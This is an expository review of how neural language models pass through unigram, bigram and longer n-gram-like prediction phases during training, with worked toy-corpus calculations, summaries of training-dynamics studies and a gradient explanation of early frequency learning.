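# Early n-gram-like phases in language model training and the later arrival of syntactic structure

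## What does it mean for a language model to behave like an n-gram model?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The neural networks behind chatbots are language models, and so are n-gram models, which are much older programs that only count which words follow which. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n−1 tokens before it, using counts from a body of text, or corpus. Early in training, a neural network makes predictions much like those of a simple n-gram model, and only later does it become sensitive to grammar and to words further back. Researchers have tried to establish how regular this order is, what causes it, and whether the early n-gram-like behavior harms later learning.

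Training a neural language model means adjusting its parameters, usually many millions of numbers, until it predicts text well. The two common types of model predict different things. Autoregressive models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 do next-token prediction, which means giving a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. Masked models such as Google's BERT predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. In both cases the parameters start out random, and each small adjustment counts as one step. Researchers save copies of the parameters along the way, called checkpoints, and test them to see what the network could do at each stage. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) saved checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. They spaced the early ones closely because the model changes fastest there, and saving every step would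 have been impractical.

### Counting, worked through on twelve tokens

Why only n−1 tokens, and not everything that came before? Because long histories almost never repeat. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences. The n-gram model therefore assumes that the last few tokens are enough. A unigram model (n = 1) ignores context altogether and uses only how often each token occurs. A bigram model (n = 2) uses the one preceding token, and its probabilities are a simple ratio:

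P(w | v) = count of "v w" / count of "v"

Suppose a corpus consists of the text "the dog barks . the cat sleeps . the dog sleeps .", which has twelve tokens, counting full stops. We treat the corpus as circular, so that the first "the" follows the last full stop and every token has a predecessor. "The" occurs three times, so its unigram probability is 3/12. "Dog" follows "the" in two of those three cases, so the bigram probability of "dog" after "the" is 2/3.

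Surprisal measures how good such predictions are. It is −log₂ P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, a token with probability 1/4 has two bits, and a token with probability 1 has zero. The average surprisal over a text is the loss, which training reduces. For the toy corpus, the calculations are as follows.

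| Pair | Occurrences | Unigram probability of second token | Surprisal (bits) | Bigram probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| . the | 3 | 3/12 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| the dog | 2 | 2/12 | 2.58 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| the cat | 1 | 1/12 | 3.58 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| dog barks | 1 | 1/12 | 3.58 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| dog sleeps | 1 | 2/12 | 2.58 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| cat sleeps | 1 | 2/12 | 2.58 | 1 | 0 |
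| barks . | 1 | 3/12 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| sleeps . | 2 | 3/12 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2.46 | | 0.40 |

A model that assigned equal probability to each of the six token types would have a loss of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, on every token. Unigram counts barely reduce the average loss here, and they raise the loss on the rare word "cat" to 3.58 bits. Nearly all the improvement comes from conditioning on the one preceding token.

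Longer n-grams can fit a corpus better without generalising to new sentences. On this corpus, a trigram model (n = 3) does no better than the bigram model, a 4-gram model lowers the average to 0.17 bits, and a 6-gram model reaches zero because it has memorised the text. Every model from the bigram upwards assigns zero probability to the grammatical sentence "the cat barks ." because "cat barks" never occurs in the corpus. Real corpora have the same gaps. In Jurafsky and Martin's table of bigram counts for eight related words from 9,332 restaurant queries, most of the counts are zero.

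The usual remedy is backoff, which uses the bigram if the corpus has too few examples of the trigram, and the unigram if it has too few of the bigram (Singh, 2023, *N-Grams and Language Models*, lecture slides). For "barks" after "the cat", the toy model would back off twice, to the unigram probability of 1/12. It would then have to lower the probabilities of the strings that do appear in the corpus so that the total stays at one. Interpolation instead always blends the estimates from all n-gram lengths.

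A masked model sees both neighbours, so a fair bigram comparison has to use both. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, multiply the probability of the candidate given the word on its left by the probability of the word on its right given the candidate, then rescale so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one. For "the ___ sleeps" in the toy corpus, "dog" gets 2/3 × 1/2 and "cat" gets 1/3 × 1. Both products are 1/3, so each word ends up with a probability of one half, although "dog" is twice as likely given only the word on the left.

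One more quantity is needed to compare two models with each other. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, Q, is from a reference distribution, P:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) · log₂( P(w) / Q(w) ), summed over all tokens w

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly. After "the", the toy bigram distribution gives 2/3 to "dog" and 1/3 to "cat", each four times its unigram probability, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The order of P and Q matters. With the unigram distribution as the reference, the divergence is infinite, because some tokens with nonzero unigram probability have zero bigram probability. Chang and Bergen use the n-gram distribution as P and the network's prediction as Q. If the reference instead gives probability one to the token that actually came next, the formula reduces to surprisal, so the ordinary loss is a special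 case of the same measure.

### Where counting fails

Bigram counts capture some grammar. In the restaurant corpus of Jurafsky and Martin, the word after "to" is usually a verb, and the word after "eat" is usually a noun or an adjective. But bigrams are unreliable when the words that must agree are not adjacent. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A bigram model predicts the verb from "cabinet" alone, so it will favour "is", because "cabinet is" will be more common than "cabinet are". A 5-gram model has "keys" in its window, but this helps only if the exact string appears often enough in the corpus. No fixed n is large enough for every sentence, because a writer can put any number of words between the subject and the verb. In another example from the paper,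 "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is", there are ten.

A rule that fails on such sentences can still score well on average, which largely explains why learners tend to adopt simple heuristics. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural using only the common nouns before it, in order. It erred on 4.2% of Wikipedia sentences overall, but on 46.4% of those where the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet". A language model's average loss hides this weakness because such sentences are rare.

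A verb's form depends on its subject, wherever the subject appears in the sentence. Linguists call such links dependency relations and define them without regard to the distance between the words. Each word attaches grammatically to another word, called its parent, and the link has a label. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, "keys" attaches to "are" as its subject, and the second "the" attaches to "cabinet" as its determiner.

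GPT-2 and BERT have a component that can follow links of this kind. Both are transformers, networks built from layers of attention heads. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, set out the computation. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and the head derives three new vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head multiplies the query of i with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

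weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

The head's output for token i is the average of all the values under these weights. The weights depend on the tokens themselves as well as their positions, so when the network has to fill in a missing "are", a head can put most of its weight on "keys" and little on "cabinet".

Trained heads do some of this. Clark and colleagues took the word with the most weight as each head's answer and checked it against annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. One of BERT's 144 heads found the verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another found the noun for a determiner 94.3% of the time, against 51.7%. Results were much weaker for the link between subject and verb, which is the one needed in the keys-and-cabinet sentence. The best head scored 58.5% there, against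 45.5% for the fixed distance. No single head was good at grammar in general. The best picked the right parent for 34.5% of all words, while always choosing the next word to the right got 26.3%. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialise in particular relations but none that handles grammar in general, and warned that attention weights may not reveal much of what such models know about syntax. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) also cites evidence that these weights are poor indicators of subject–verb agreement. A head's weights are therefore useful but fallible evidence of what the network does with grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call the specialisation of heads in grammatical relations Syntactic Attention Structure.

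The other way to look for grammar is to test behaviour. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the standard test for English, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable. A model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Chen and colleagues illustrate the test with "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A masked model has no natural way to score a whole sentence, so they hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens. A next-token bigram model can't use the subject to choose between these two sentences. They differ only in the last word, and the model gives the higher probability to whichever of "himself" and "themselves" is more common after "respect", so its choice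 would be the same if the subject were "this man".

Warstadt and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, built from 3.1 billion tokens, on the whole benchmark. It scored 61.2%, against 81.5% for GPT-2 and 88.6% for individual human judges. On reflexives like "themselves" it scored 47.9%, slightly below chance, while GPT-2 scored 99.6%. Putting an adjective between a determiner and its noun ("that nice man" for "that man") lowered the 5-gram model's score by 35 points on average and the neural models' scores by between 3 and 5. But the 5-gram model did far better than chance in some categories, such as which verbs can take which objects, where it scored 71.9% to GPT-2's 78.3%. A good score there is therefore weak evidence that a model uses more than neighbouring words. Another limitation is that Warstadt and colleagues generated the test sentences from templates, which often yields little structural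 variety and implausible meanings, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). Manna and colleagues add that the two sentences in a pair are not always well matched.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The network behaves like an n-gram model" can mean at least three things, and they do not stand or fall together.

A language model can behave like an n-gram model in the sense that its predictions resemble those of an n-gram model. Chang and Bergen tested for this by using KL divergence to compare the two sets of predictions on the same text at successive checkpoints. A falling divergence is not enough to show that the network has learned n-gram statistics of a given order. In the toy corpus, a model that moves from uniform predictions to unigram frequencies also gets closer to the bigram distribution, from 2.19 bits away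 to 2.06 on average, without having learned any bigrams. It is better evidence if the network approaches the bigram predictions after it has begun to move away from the unigram ones, and later moves away from the bigram predictions too. An "n-gram-like phase" is a stretch of training in which the network's predictions are closer to those of some n-gram model than they are before or after. The term describes only the predictions, not how the network computes them.

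Behaving like an n-gram model can also mean doing well on text that has only n-gram structure. We can test this by generating such text, for instance by drawing each token at random from the bigram probabilities given the previous token. On an endless text generated from the toy corpus's bigrams, no predictor could average less than 0.40 bits, because the text has no other structure to use. A network that comes near this floor has learned the bigram statistics. On ordinary text, it may still use much more than bigrams, and its predictions could be very different from a bigram model's. Chen and colleagues ran a similar-looking test in which they cut short fragments out of real documents, hid one token in each, and measured the probability that the model gave to it. This shows how well a model uses a short context, but even a six-word fragment can contain a grammatical relation, as in "the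 keys to the cabinet are".

The strongest reading is that some part of the network computes n-gram statistics. Neither kind of behavioural evidence can establish this, since a network might produce bigram-like predictions through a computation spread over all its parameters. It might also keep a bigram component to the end of training, with other components overriding it so often that the outputs don't reveal it. Testing this reading therefore requires examining the network's internals. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half their attention on the previous token and five that did the same for the next token. An n-gram computation in a masked model would need heads of this kind. But attention weights only show which tokens a head draws on. To establish that such a head computes n-gram statistics, one would have to show that its output matches the counts and that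 removing the head makes the network's n-gram-like predictions worse.

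## Do predictions pass through unigram, bigram and longer n-gram stages in order?

Predictions pass through these stages roughly in order in the models that researchers have tracked through training. They come to resemble word frequencies first, then bigram probabilities and, where researchers have checked, longer n-grams. The stages overlap, and a network can already be using context while its predictions most closely resemble plain word frequencies. Showing that predictions resemble those of an n-gram model is also much easier than explaining why they do.

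### From frequencies to pairs

The pattern first appeared in networks that predict characters. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one character at a time and carry a memory forward, on *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. They also trained small networks that received only the last n characters, and measured the KL divergence between these networks' predictions and an LSTM's, in both directions, over the first three passes through the data. The LSTM behaved like the one-character network for the first few iterations, then most resembled the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn.

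A network with one character of context corresponds to a bigram model, because the n in n-gram includes the predicted item. The comparison therefore included no unigram model and could not reveal a unigram stage. It also used trained networks, whereas later studies use counts. This makes little difference with short windows. On *War and Peace*, the one-character network and the matching count model both had a loss of 2.399. With four characters of context, the network's loss was 1.451 and the count model's was 1.314, so the comparisons with longer windows are weaker evidence about actual n-gram models.

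Chang and Bergen used real counts, and tokens instead of characters. They trained two autoregressive models (an LSTM and a GPT-2-style transformer) and two masked models (a bidirectional LSTM and a BERT-style transformer), with 37 to 109 million parameters each. On held-out text, all four models' predictions approached the unigram distribution early in training and then moved away from it. They did the same with the bigram distribution, reaching their closest point later.

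Chang and Bergen point out that general improvement in prediction can't by itself explain the later retreat. The learning curves of single words show the same overshoot. An untrained network gives every token about the same probability, which is higher than the actual frequency of a rare word such as "lollipop". Early in training, the LSTM's surprisal for "lollipop" rose towards the value implied by the word's frequency alone, so the network did worse than random guessing on that word before it did better.

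As in the toy corpus, the bigram divergence began to fall while the networks were still learning frequencies. Suppose a network's prediction Q ignores the context altogether. For next-token prediction, its average divergence from the bigram distribution then splits into two parts:

average KL(bigram, Q) = average KL(bigram, unigram) + KL(unigram, Q)

The first part depends only on the corpus, and the second shrinks to zero as Q approaches the word frequencies. Chang and Bergen calculated the first part as 3.86 bits for next-token prediction and 5.88 bits for their two-sided bigrams. The early fall took the networks roughly to these levels, so most of their early approach to bigrams was unigram learning. The evidence for a separate bigram stage is that the predictions kept moving towards the bigram distribution while moving away from the unigram one, and only later moved away from the bigram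 distribution too.

An LSTM processes tokens one after another, so it is unsurprising that it relies on the previous one. But in GPT-2 and BERT, which are transformers, the vectors that encode position start out random, and nothing in the architecture favours the neighbouring token. Chang and Bergen suggest that the two stages may come from the task of predicting words, or from learning from word statistics in general.

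Word frequency also strongly predicted the order in which the networks learned individual words. For 611 words that young children typically learn, Chang and Bergen defined a word's age of acquisition as the training step at which its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its minimum. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in this age across the four networks, compared with 1% of the variation in the age at which children learn the words.

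### On to 5-grams and beyond

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture five times, each with a different random initialization and data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. The first checkpoints were 100 steps apart and the last were 25,000 steps apart. At each checkpoint, they measured surprisal on the same million held-out tokens and correlated it with surprisals from n-gram models built on the training set. The correlation with the unigram model peaked at around step 1,000 of a million. The correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

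A correlation between surprisals is a looser measure than the KL divergence. It uses only the probability each model gave to the token that came next, and it can be perfect even if one model's surprisals are all twice the other's. A peak in the correlation means that tokens with high surprisal under one model also tend to have high surprisal under the other.

At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the networks generated were "the", a comma or a full stop, and the prompt "This is" produced a string of commas. By step 1,000, the networks were repeating common short phrases. One completion began "This is a few of the first of the same of the world's", and 86.5% of completions contained "of the first". At step 10,000, the same prompt produced "This is a great way to make a difference in your life." However, 10.8% of completions still contained the same three-word phrase at least three times, compared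 with 4.7% at the end of training.

These samples make the predictions look much more lopsided than they were, because Chang and colleagues generated them at a temperature of 0.3. This means raising every probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescaling before drawing a token, so a token that was ten times as probable as another becomes about 2,000 times as probable. The 99.8% still shows which tokens the network ranked highest at step 100.

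The samples also don't fully match the correlations. By correlation, the networks were most like a unigram model at about step 1,000, but by then their samples already included "of the first", which depends on context. So "stage" is misleading if it suggests a period when a network uses only unigram frequencies.

The networks never predicted some tokens better than they did in the unigram stage. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were both among the 1% least probable under the 5-gram model and among the 1% that the networks seemed to learn earliest. For 89% of them, surprisal reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps, then climbed and fluctuated by more than 2.5 bits over the rest of training. Predictions for nearly all of the 122 tokens never got more than 5% better than chance. The networks ended up with lower surprisal on tokens with high 5-gram probability and were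 less likely to get worse at predicting them during training. Chang and colleagues conclude that training consists of early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of the improbable cases.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and compared its predictions with those of a large family of n-gram rules. Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context and keeps each token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that any token can match. The rule then predicts the next token from the counts of training strings that fit the resulting pattern. In one story, the phrase "Roxy loved to" came after a full stop, and the best-fitting rule kept the full stop, "loved" and "to" but replaced "Roxy" with a wildcard. Both the rule and the transformer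 predicted "play", but the next word in the story was "climb".

For each prediction, Nguyen found the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's, repeating the search for each context length from one to seven tokens. For rules with four tokens or fewer, the distance fell and then began to rise, and it reached its minimum later for longer rules. With six or seven tokens, it was still falling when training ended. This agrees with the order found in the correlation study, using different data and a measure that compares whole distributions. But because the distance never began to rise for the longest contexts, the results give no evidence of a 7-gram phase.

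### A looser match on tests of grammar

The studies discussed so far compare predictions token by token. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, asked whether networks succeed and fail on the same points of grammar as n-gram models do. They scored a small GPT-2-style network on each of the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP at many points in training, then correlated the 67 accuracies from each checkpoint with those of other models. Two models with the same average accuracy can still have a low correlation if they do well on different sets.

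The unigram model, which compares sentences only by word frequency, was perfect on seven of the sets, scored 98.1% on another and got every pair wrong in eight more. The network's correlation with it was strong at first and dropped quickly. But even at the start, the network did well on four of the eight sets where the unigram model failed completely. On three others of those eight, it began with 0% accuracy and improved later. This is good evidence of an early preference for frequent words, since a network with no preferences would have started near 50%.

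After this, the network was closer to the bigram model than to the other n-gram models, though this correlation peaked early and then declined. Choshen and colleagues also found sets where accuracy started high and then fell. In one of them, the simple rule of preferring "she" or "he" to "herself" or "himself" gives perfect accuracy. An n-gram model can easily learn such a rule, and a network that replaces it with a more general one will score lower on that set, at least for a time.

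Choshen and colleagues also trained two simplified versions of their network that had no information about word order. One was a bag-of-words model that averaged over all the preceding words, and the other averaged over only the last five. Early in training, both correlated better with the full network than any n-gram model did. Later, the n-gram models, which use word order, correlated better. Choshen and colleagues infer that a network early in training relies more on which words came before than on their order.

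The cut-down models may owe some of this early advantage to being neural networks trained on the same text and by the same method as the full model. Choshen and colleagues found that neural models tend to share strengths and weaknesses that 5-gram models lack. Such a shared bias doesn't easily explain why the n-gram models later overtook the cut-down ones, so the finding about word order is probably at least partly right. It is at least a reason to doubt that a network has learned only bigram statistics by the time it leaves the unigram stage. An unordered list of nearby words is also a simple statistic, and none of the token-by-token studies above tested it as an alternative.

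The two kinds of evidence need not conflict. The sentences in a BLiMP pair are nearly identical, so the words they share have little effect on which one scores higher. A network that outputs mostly "the" and commas can still have weak contextual preferences, and comparing the two sentences' scores will reveal them.

### Three simple measures and their weights

The largest study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), covers 1,418 autoregressive model instances, counting each checkpoint separately, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most are transformers, but some belong to two newer families, Mamba and RWKV, that process text without transformer-style attention. Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on words from web sentences that did not occur in any of the training data, and computed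 n-gram probabilities from the models' two training datasets, The Pile and OpenWebText. In every model, the correlation between the model's predictions and n-gram probability peaked later for larger n, up to 5. As the correlation with longer n-grams grew, the correlation with shorter ones fell.

Raw correlations like these are hard to interpret because the n-gram models make similar predictions. A word with a high unigram probability tends to have a high 5-gram probability too. In Chang and colleagues' data, the correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.63. Backoff to shorter strings adds to the overlap. A network that predicted purely by frequency would therefore have a correlation of about 0.63 with the 5-gram model without having learned any 5-grams.

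Michaelov and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a linear regression at each checkpoint:

log P(word, network) = a · log P(unigram) + b · log P(5-gram) + c · similarity + error

They rescaled all the variables to the same spread so that the weights a, b and c are comparable. Each weight shows how the network's prediction changes with one measure while the other two stay constant. Similarity is how close the word is in meaning to its context. They measured it as the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the preceding words. The vectors came from fastText, a method that gives related words similar vectors.

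With only the two n-gram measures in the regression, the arithmetic is easy to follow. If r(x, y) is the correlation between x and y, the weight on 5-grams is

b = [r(network, 5-gram) − r(unigram, 5-gram) · r(network, unigram)] / [1 − r(unigram, 5-gram)²]

For the network that predicts purely by frequency, r(network, unigram) is 1 and the other two correlations are both 0.63, so b is zero. The 5-gram correlation that the network gets from frequencies alone does not contribute to b.

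The weights went through three phases. In the first, the weight on unigram probability rose steeply from around zero to its peak, and the weight on similarity rose with it. The weight on 5-grams did not rise and dipped slightly below zero, although by then the networks were much better than chance. In the second phase, the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight climbed sharply. In the third, the weights began to settle. The first phase is stronger evidence for a unigram stage than any raw correlation, because the weights separate the effect of a word's frequency from that of the longer strings that frequent words occur in.

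The paper's abstract reports that the three measures explain up to 98% of the variance in the networks' predictions. That figure comes from the unigram peak early in training, not from finished models. At the peak, the regressions explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model, because the networks had learned little besides frequencies and the regressions included frequency. The fit then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and dropped furthest in the largest, but after the first 128 steps the regressions always explained at least half the variance in every model.

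Heuristics can explain the remaining half of the variance without producing half of what a trained network does. Five-gram counts are a fairly good guide to what people write. A perfect predictor of English would also give high probability to common continuations, so its log-probabilities would correlate with those of five-grams however it worked. The unexplained variance in the large models leaves room for grammar and distant context, but the regression can't identify its source. Michaelov and colleagues do note that in Pythia, a family of transformers released with their checkpoints for research, the larger models begin to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the third phase.

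### Does the order depend on the network?

The random starting point makes little difference. In Chang and colleagues' five runs, surprisals correlated at above 0.95 between any two runs from step 1,000 onwards. Agreement was highest almost exactly when the networks were closest to the unigram distribution. It dipped as they approached the 5-gram distribution and then increased for the rest of training. There seems to be essentially one way to match word frequencies and somewhat more freedom in what to learn next. Even so, a token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

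Surprisal for many tokens drops or jumps suddenly partway through training, at about the same step in each run. The runs used the data in different orders, so no particular batch of text can have caused these changes. Chang and colleagues conclude that the changes must depend on what the network has already learned, and that some abilities can only develop after others. The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that bigrams are a prerequisite for trigrams. A network might learn both from the start and learn bigrams faster.

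Model size affects how far networks move beyond short n-grams and, less predictably, when they enter each phase. Michaelov and colleagues found that small models ended up about as close to 5-gram predictions as large ones, but also stayed closer to the shorter n-grams, while large models moved away from them. Small networks may lack the capacity for anything better. The error counts of Karpathy and colleagues fit this explanation at a far smaller scale. Their best LSTM had 26 times the parameters of their smallest and made about 44,000 fewer errors on the same test text. At least one of nine short n-gram models would have avoided 36,000 of the errors it eliminated. Larger Pythia models entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes that Michaelov and colleagues tested entered them later.

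The number of tokens a model has processed doesn't by itself account for the timing either. Models trained on OpenWebText processed about half a million tokens per step, a quarter as many as the Pythia models, but generally reached the phases in fewer steps.

To compare architectures, Michaelov and colleagues trained six transformer, six Mamba and six RWKV models of 130 to 169 million parameters, feeding the same sequences to all three kinds at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more, both between random starts and between architectures. Attention is therefore unlikely to produce the sequence of phases. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained for only 4,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, so the results show only that the early phases do not require a transformer.

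Choshen and colleagues found that training data had more influence than random initialization, though this influence weakened as training went on. When they compared two sizes of GPT-2 at points of equal loss, the correlation between the two models' BLiMP results was above 0.9. But the neural network was not most similar to five-gram models when its average score matched theirs. Overall performance is therefore a good guide to which points of grammar a neural model has learned, but not when comparing neural models with n-gram models.

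It is unclear whether masked models such as BERT go through the longer n-gram stages. Chang and Bergen studied two models that predict words from context on both sides, but did not look beyond bigrams. The evidence for a sequence of peaks up to 5-grams comes entirely from autoregressive models. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may be the decisive cause of the phases, but they did not test this idea on any other task.

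### Resemblance and what lies behind it

A network whose predictions look like bigram predictions may have learned bigrams, or it may have learned something more general that usually gives the same answer. Rare cases can distinguish the two explanations when both fit the common ones. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) used adjective order to do this. English speakers prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box", although both are grammatical. The researchers collected 9,396 sentences with two adjectives before a noun from a corpus, swapped the adjectives, and counted how often a Pythia model gave the original order the higher probability.

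Bigram counts from the training data do very well at this. Picking whichever adjective pair is more common in The Pile gives the right answer in 86.8% of cases. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 88.1% when given only the phrase and 91.7% when also given the sentence before it. Trigram counts scored only 76.7% because many of the three-word strings never occur in The Pile.

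In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Jumelet and colleagues again found three phases. First, correlations with unigram and bigram counts rose quickly while the model still had no clear preference about adjective order. The preferences then formed rapidly and were stable by about batch 2,000, or 1.4% of the way through training. After that, the main change was in how the model used the rest of the sentence.

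These results are consistent with bigram learning. To test whether the models also generalised, Jumelet and colleagues looked at adjective pairs that a model had not yet seen in either order at a given checkpoint, for which bigram counts give no guidance. All but 39 of the pairs occur somewhere in The Pile, so they went through the first 14,000 batches in training order and recorded when each pair first appeared. On the unseen pairs, models of 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters still chose the original order up to about 85% of the time. Accuracy declined later, probably because the pairs that remained unseen were harder.

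Simple counts give less than 85%. The frequency of the two adjectives alone gives 55.2% across the full set. Counting which adjective more often follows the preceding word gives 61.7%, and counting which more often comes directly before the noun gives 60.6%. A complete bigram model would combine these clues and might beat each of them, so the gap between these figures and 85% does not precisely measure generalisation. It is still hard to explain the result by stored adjective pairs, since the model had seen none in training.

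Nguyen's best-known result is that, at the end of training, his n-gram rules matched the transformer's most likely next token in 79% of cases on TinyStories, and in 68% of cases for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. These percentages can be misread, because he chose the best of up to 378 rules for each prediction after seeing what the transformer predicted. His TinyStories results show how much this choice contributes, using a slightly different measure of distance that gives a top figure of 78%.

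| How the rule is chosen | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In advance: longest string found in the training data | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Afterwards: best ordinary n-gram | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Afterwards: best rule, with dropped tokens and wildcards | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |

A single rule chosen in advance reaches 56.7%. Choosing among ordinary n-grams with hindsight adds about nine points, and including the wider family of rules adds another twelve. Nguyen states that his rules describe predictions but do not explain them, because the method does not identify in advance which rule will fit.

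*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) cites a proof that transformers can represent any n-gram model, but adds that this is no evidence that they rely on n-gram statistics in practice. Transformers learned arbitrary next-symbol probabilities in artificial text less well than counting methods did. Researchers studying bigram subnetworks look among the parameters for something like a table of bigrams.

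Adjective order shows how a network's predictions could correlate with a bigram model's without the network memorising word pairs. Some linguists have proposed that English orders adjectives by type, with size before colour, as in "the big red house". A network that had learned such regularities would agree with the bigram counts on most pairs in the training data, because the people who produced the text follow the same regularities. It would also do well on pairs it had never seen.

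## Why would a network learn low-order statistics first?

A few lines of algebra explain the unigram stage well, but the later stages have no explanation as good. The leading proposal for them is the distributional simplicity bias, the idea that networks trained by gradient descent tend to exploit low-order statistics, which involve one token or a few at a time, before higher-order ones. Experiments on image classifiers and language models support it, but the proofs apply only to networks far simpler than GPT-2 or BERT. Alternatively, networks may favour whatever is most frequent in the data, and simple patterns may happen to be the frequent ones.

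### Word frequencies need no context

At each position, a language model condenses the context into a vector h and uses it to give every token w a score:

z(w) = b(w) + u(w) · h

The vector u(w) and the number b(w) are parameters. The number, known as the output bias, is the same in every context. The model then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one:

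P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σᵥ exp(z(v))

Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss as that parameter changes. If the token that actually comes next is a, and surprisal uses natural logarithms, then

loss = −ln P(a) = −z(a) + ln Σᵥ exp(z(v))

Raising b(w) by a tiny amount changes the second term by P(w) times that amount. If w is the token that came next, it also lowers the first term by the full amount. Averaging over the corpus gives

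gradient for b(w) = average predicted probability of w − actual frequency of w

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the biases of tokens that the model predicts too rarely and lowers the biases of those it predicts too often. In the toy corpus, an untrained model gives each of the six token types a probability of 1/6, or 2/12. "The" makes up 3/12 of the tokens, so the gradient for its bias is 2/12 − 3/12 = −1/12, and the bias goes up. "Cat" makes up 1/12, so the gradient is +1/12 and the bias goes down. The model's surprisal on "cat" therefore rises at first, as the LSTM's surprisal on "lollipop" does.

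Learning to use the context takes longer because h comes from random parameters at first. While h carries no information about the next token, no choice of b(w) and u(w) can predict better than the unigram distribution, so the output layer can learn only word frequencies. If h has a nonzero average, u(w) can align with that average and act like a bias, so even a network without output biases, such as GPT-2, can fit word frequencies.

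This explanation is incomplete, because h is not entirely uninformative even in an untrained transformer. Each token starts with its own random vector, so h already depends on the token that the network has just read, which is all the context a bigram model needs. To see why bigrams still take longer, suppose that the model adds a separate number m(v, w) to the score of w whenever the preceding token is v. The same calculation gives

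gradient for m(v, w) = frequency of v × (average predicted probability of w after v − P(w | v))

Only the positions that follow v contribute, so this gradient can't exceed the frequency of v. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, the limit is 1/10,000. Every position in the corpus contributes to the gradient for an output bias. Transformers also have to produce m(v, w) from a vector for v and a vector for w, rather than adjusting it directly. The gradient for each vector is proportional to the size of the other, which is small at the start of training.

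Gradient size is only a rough guide to how fast a parameter changes. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so a parameter with small gradients can still change quickly. But even with Adam, every position provides evidence about a bias, while evidence about a particular bigram is rare and noisy.

The best a network can do while ignoring its input is to always give the output with the lowest average loss, called the optimal constant solution. For next-token prediction, this is the unigram distribution. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learned to assign items to broad and narrow categories. They used squared error, for which the optimal constant solution is the average of the correct outputs.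 Linear networks with bias terms and convolutional image networks both first changed their outputs without distinguishing between inputs. Their average outputs came close to the optimal constant solution and then moved away from it, much as language models do with the unigram distribution.

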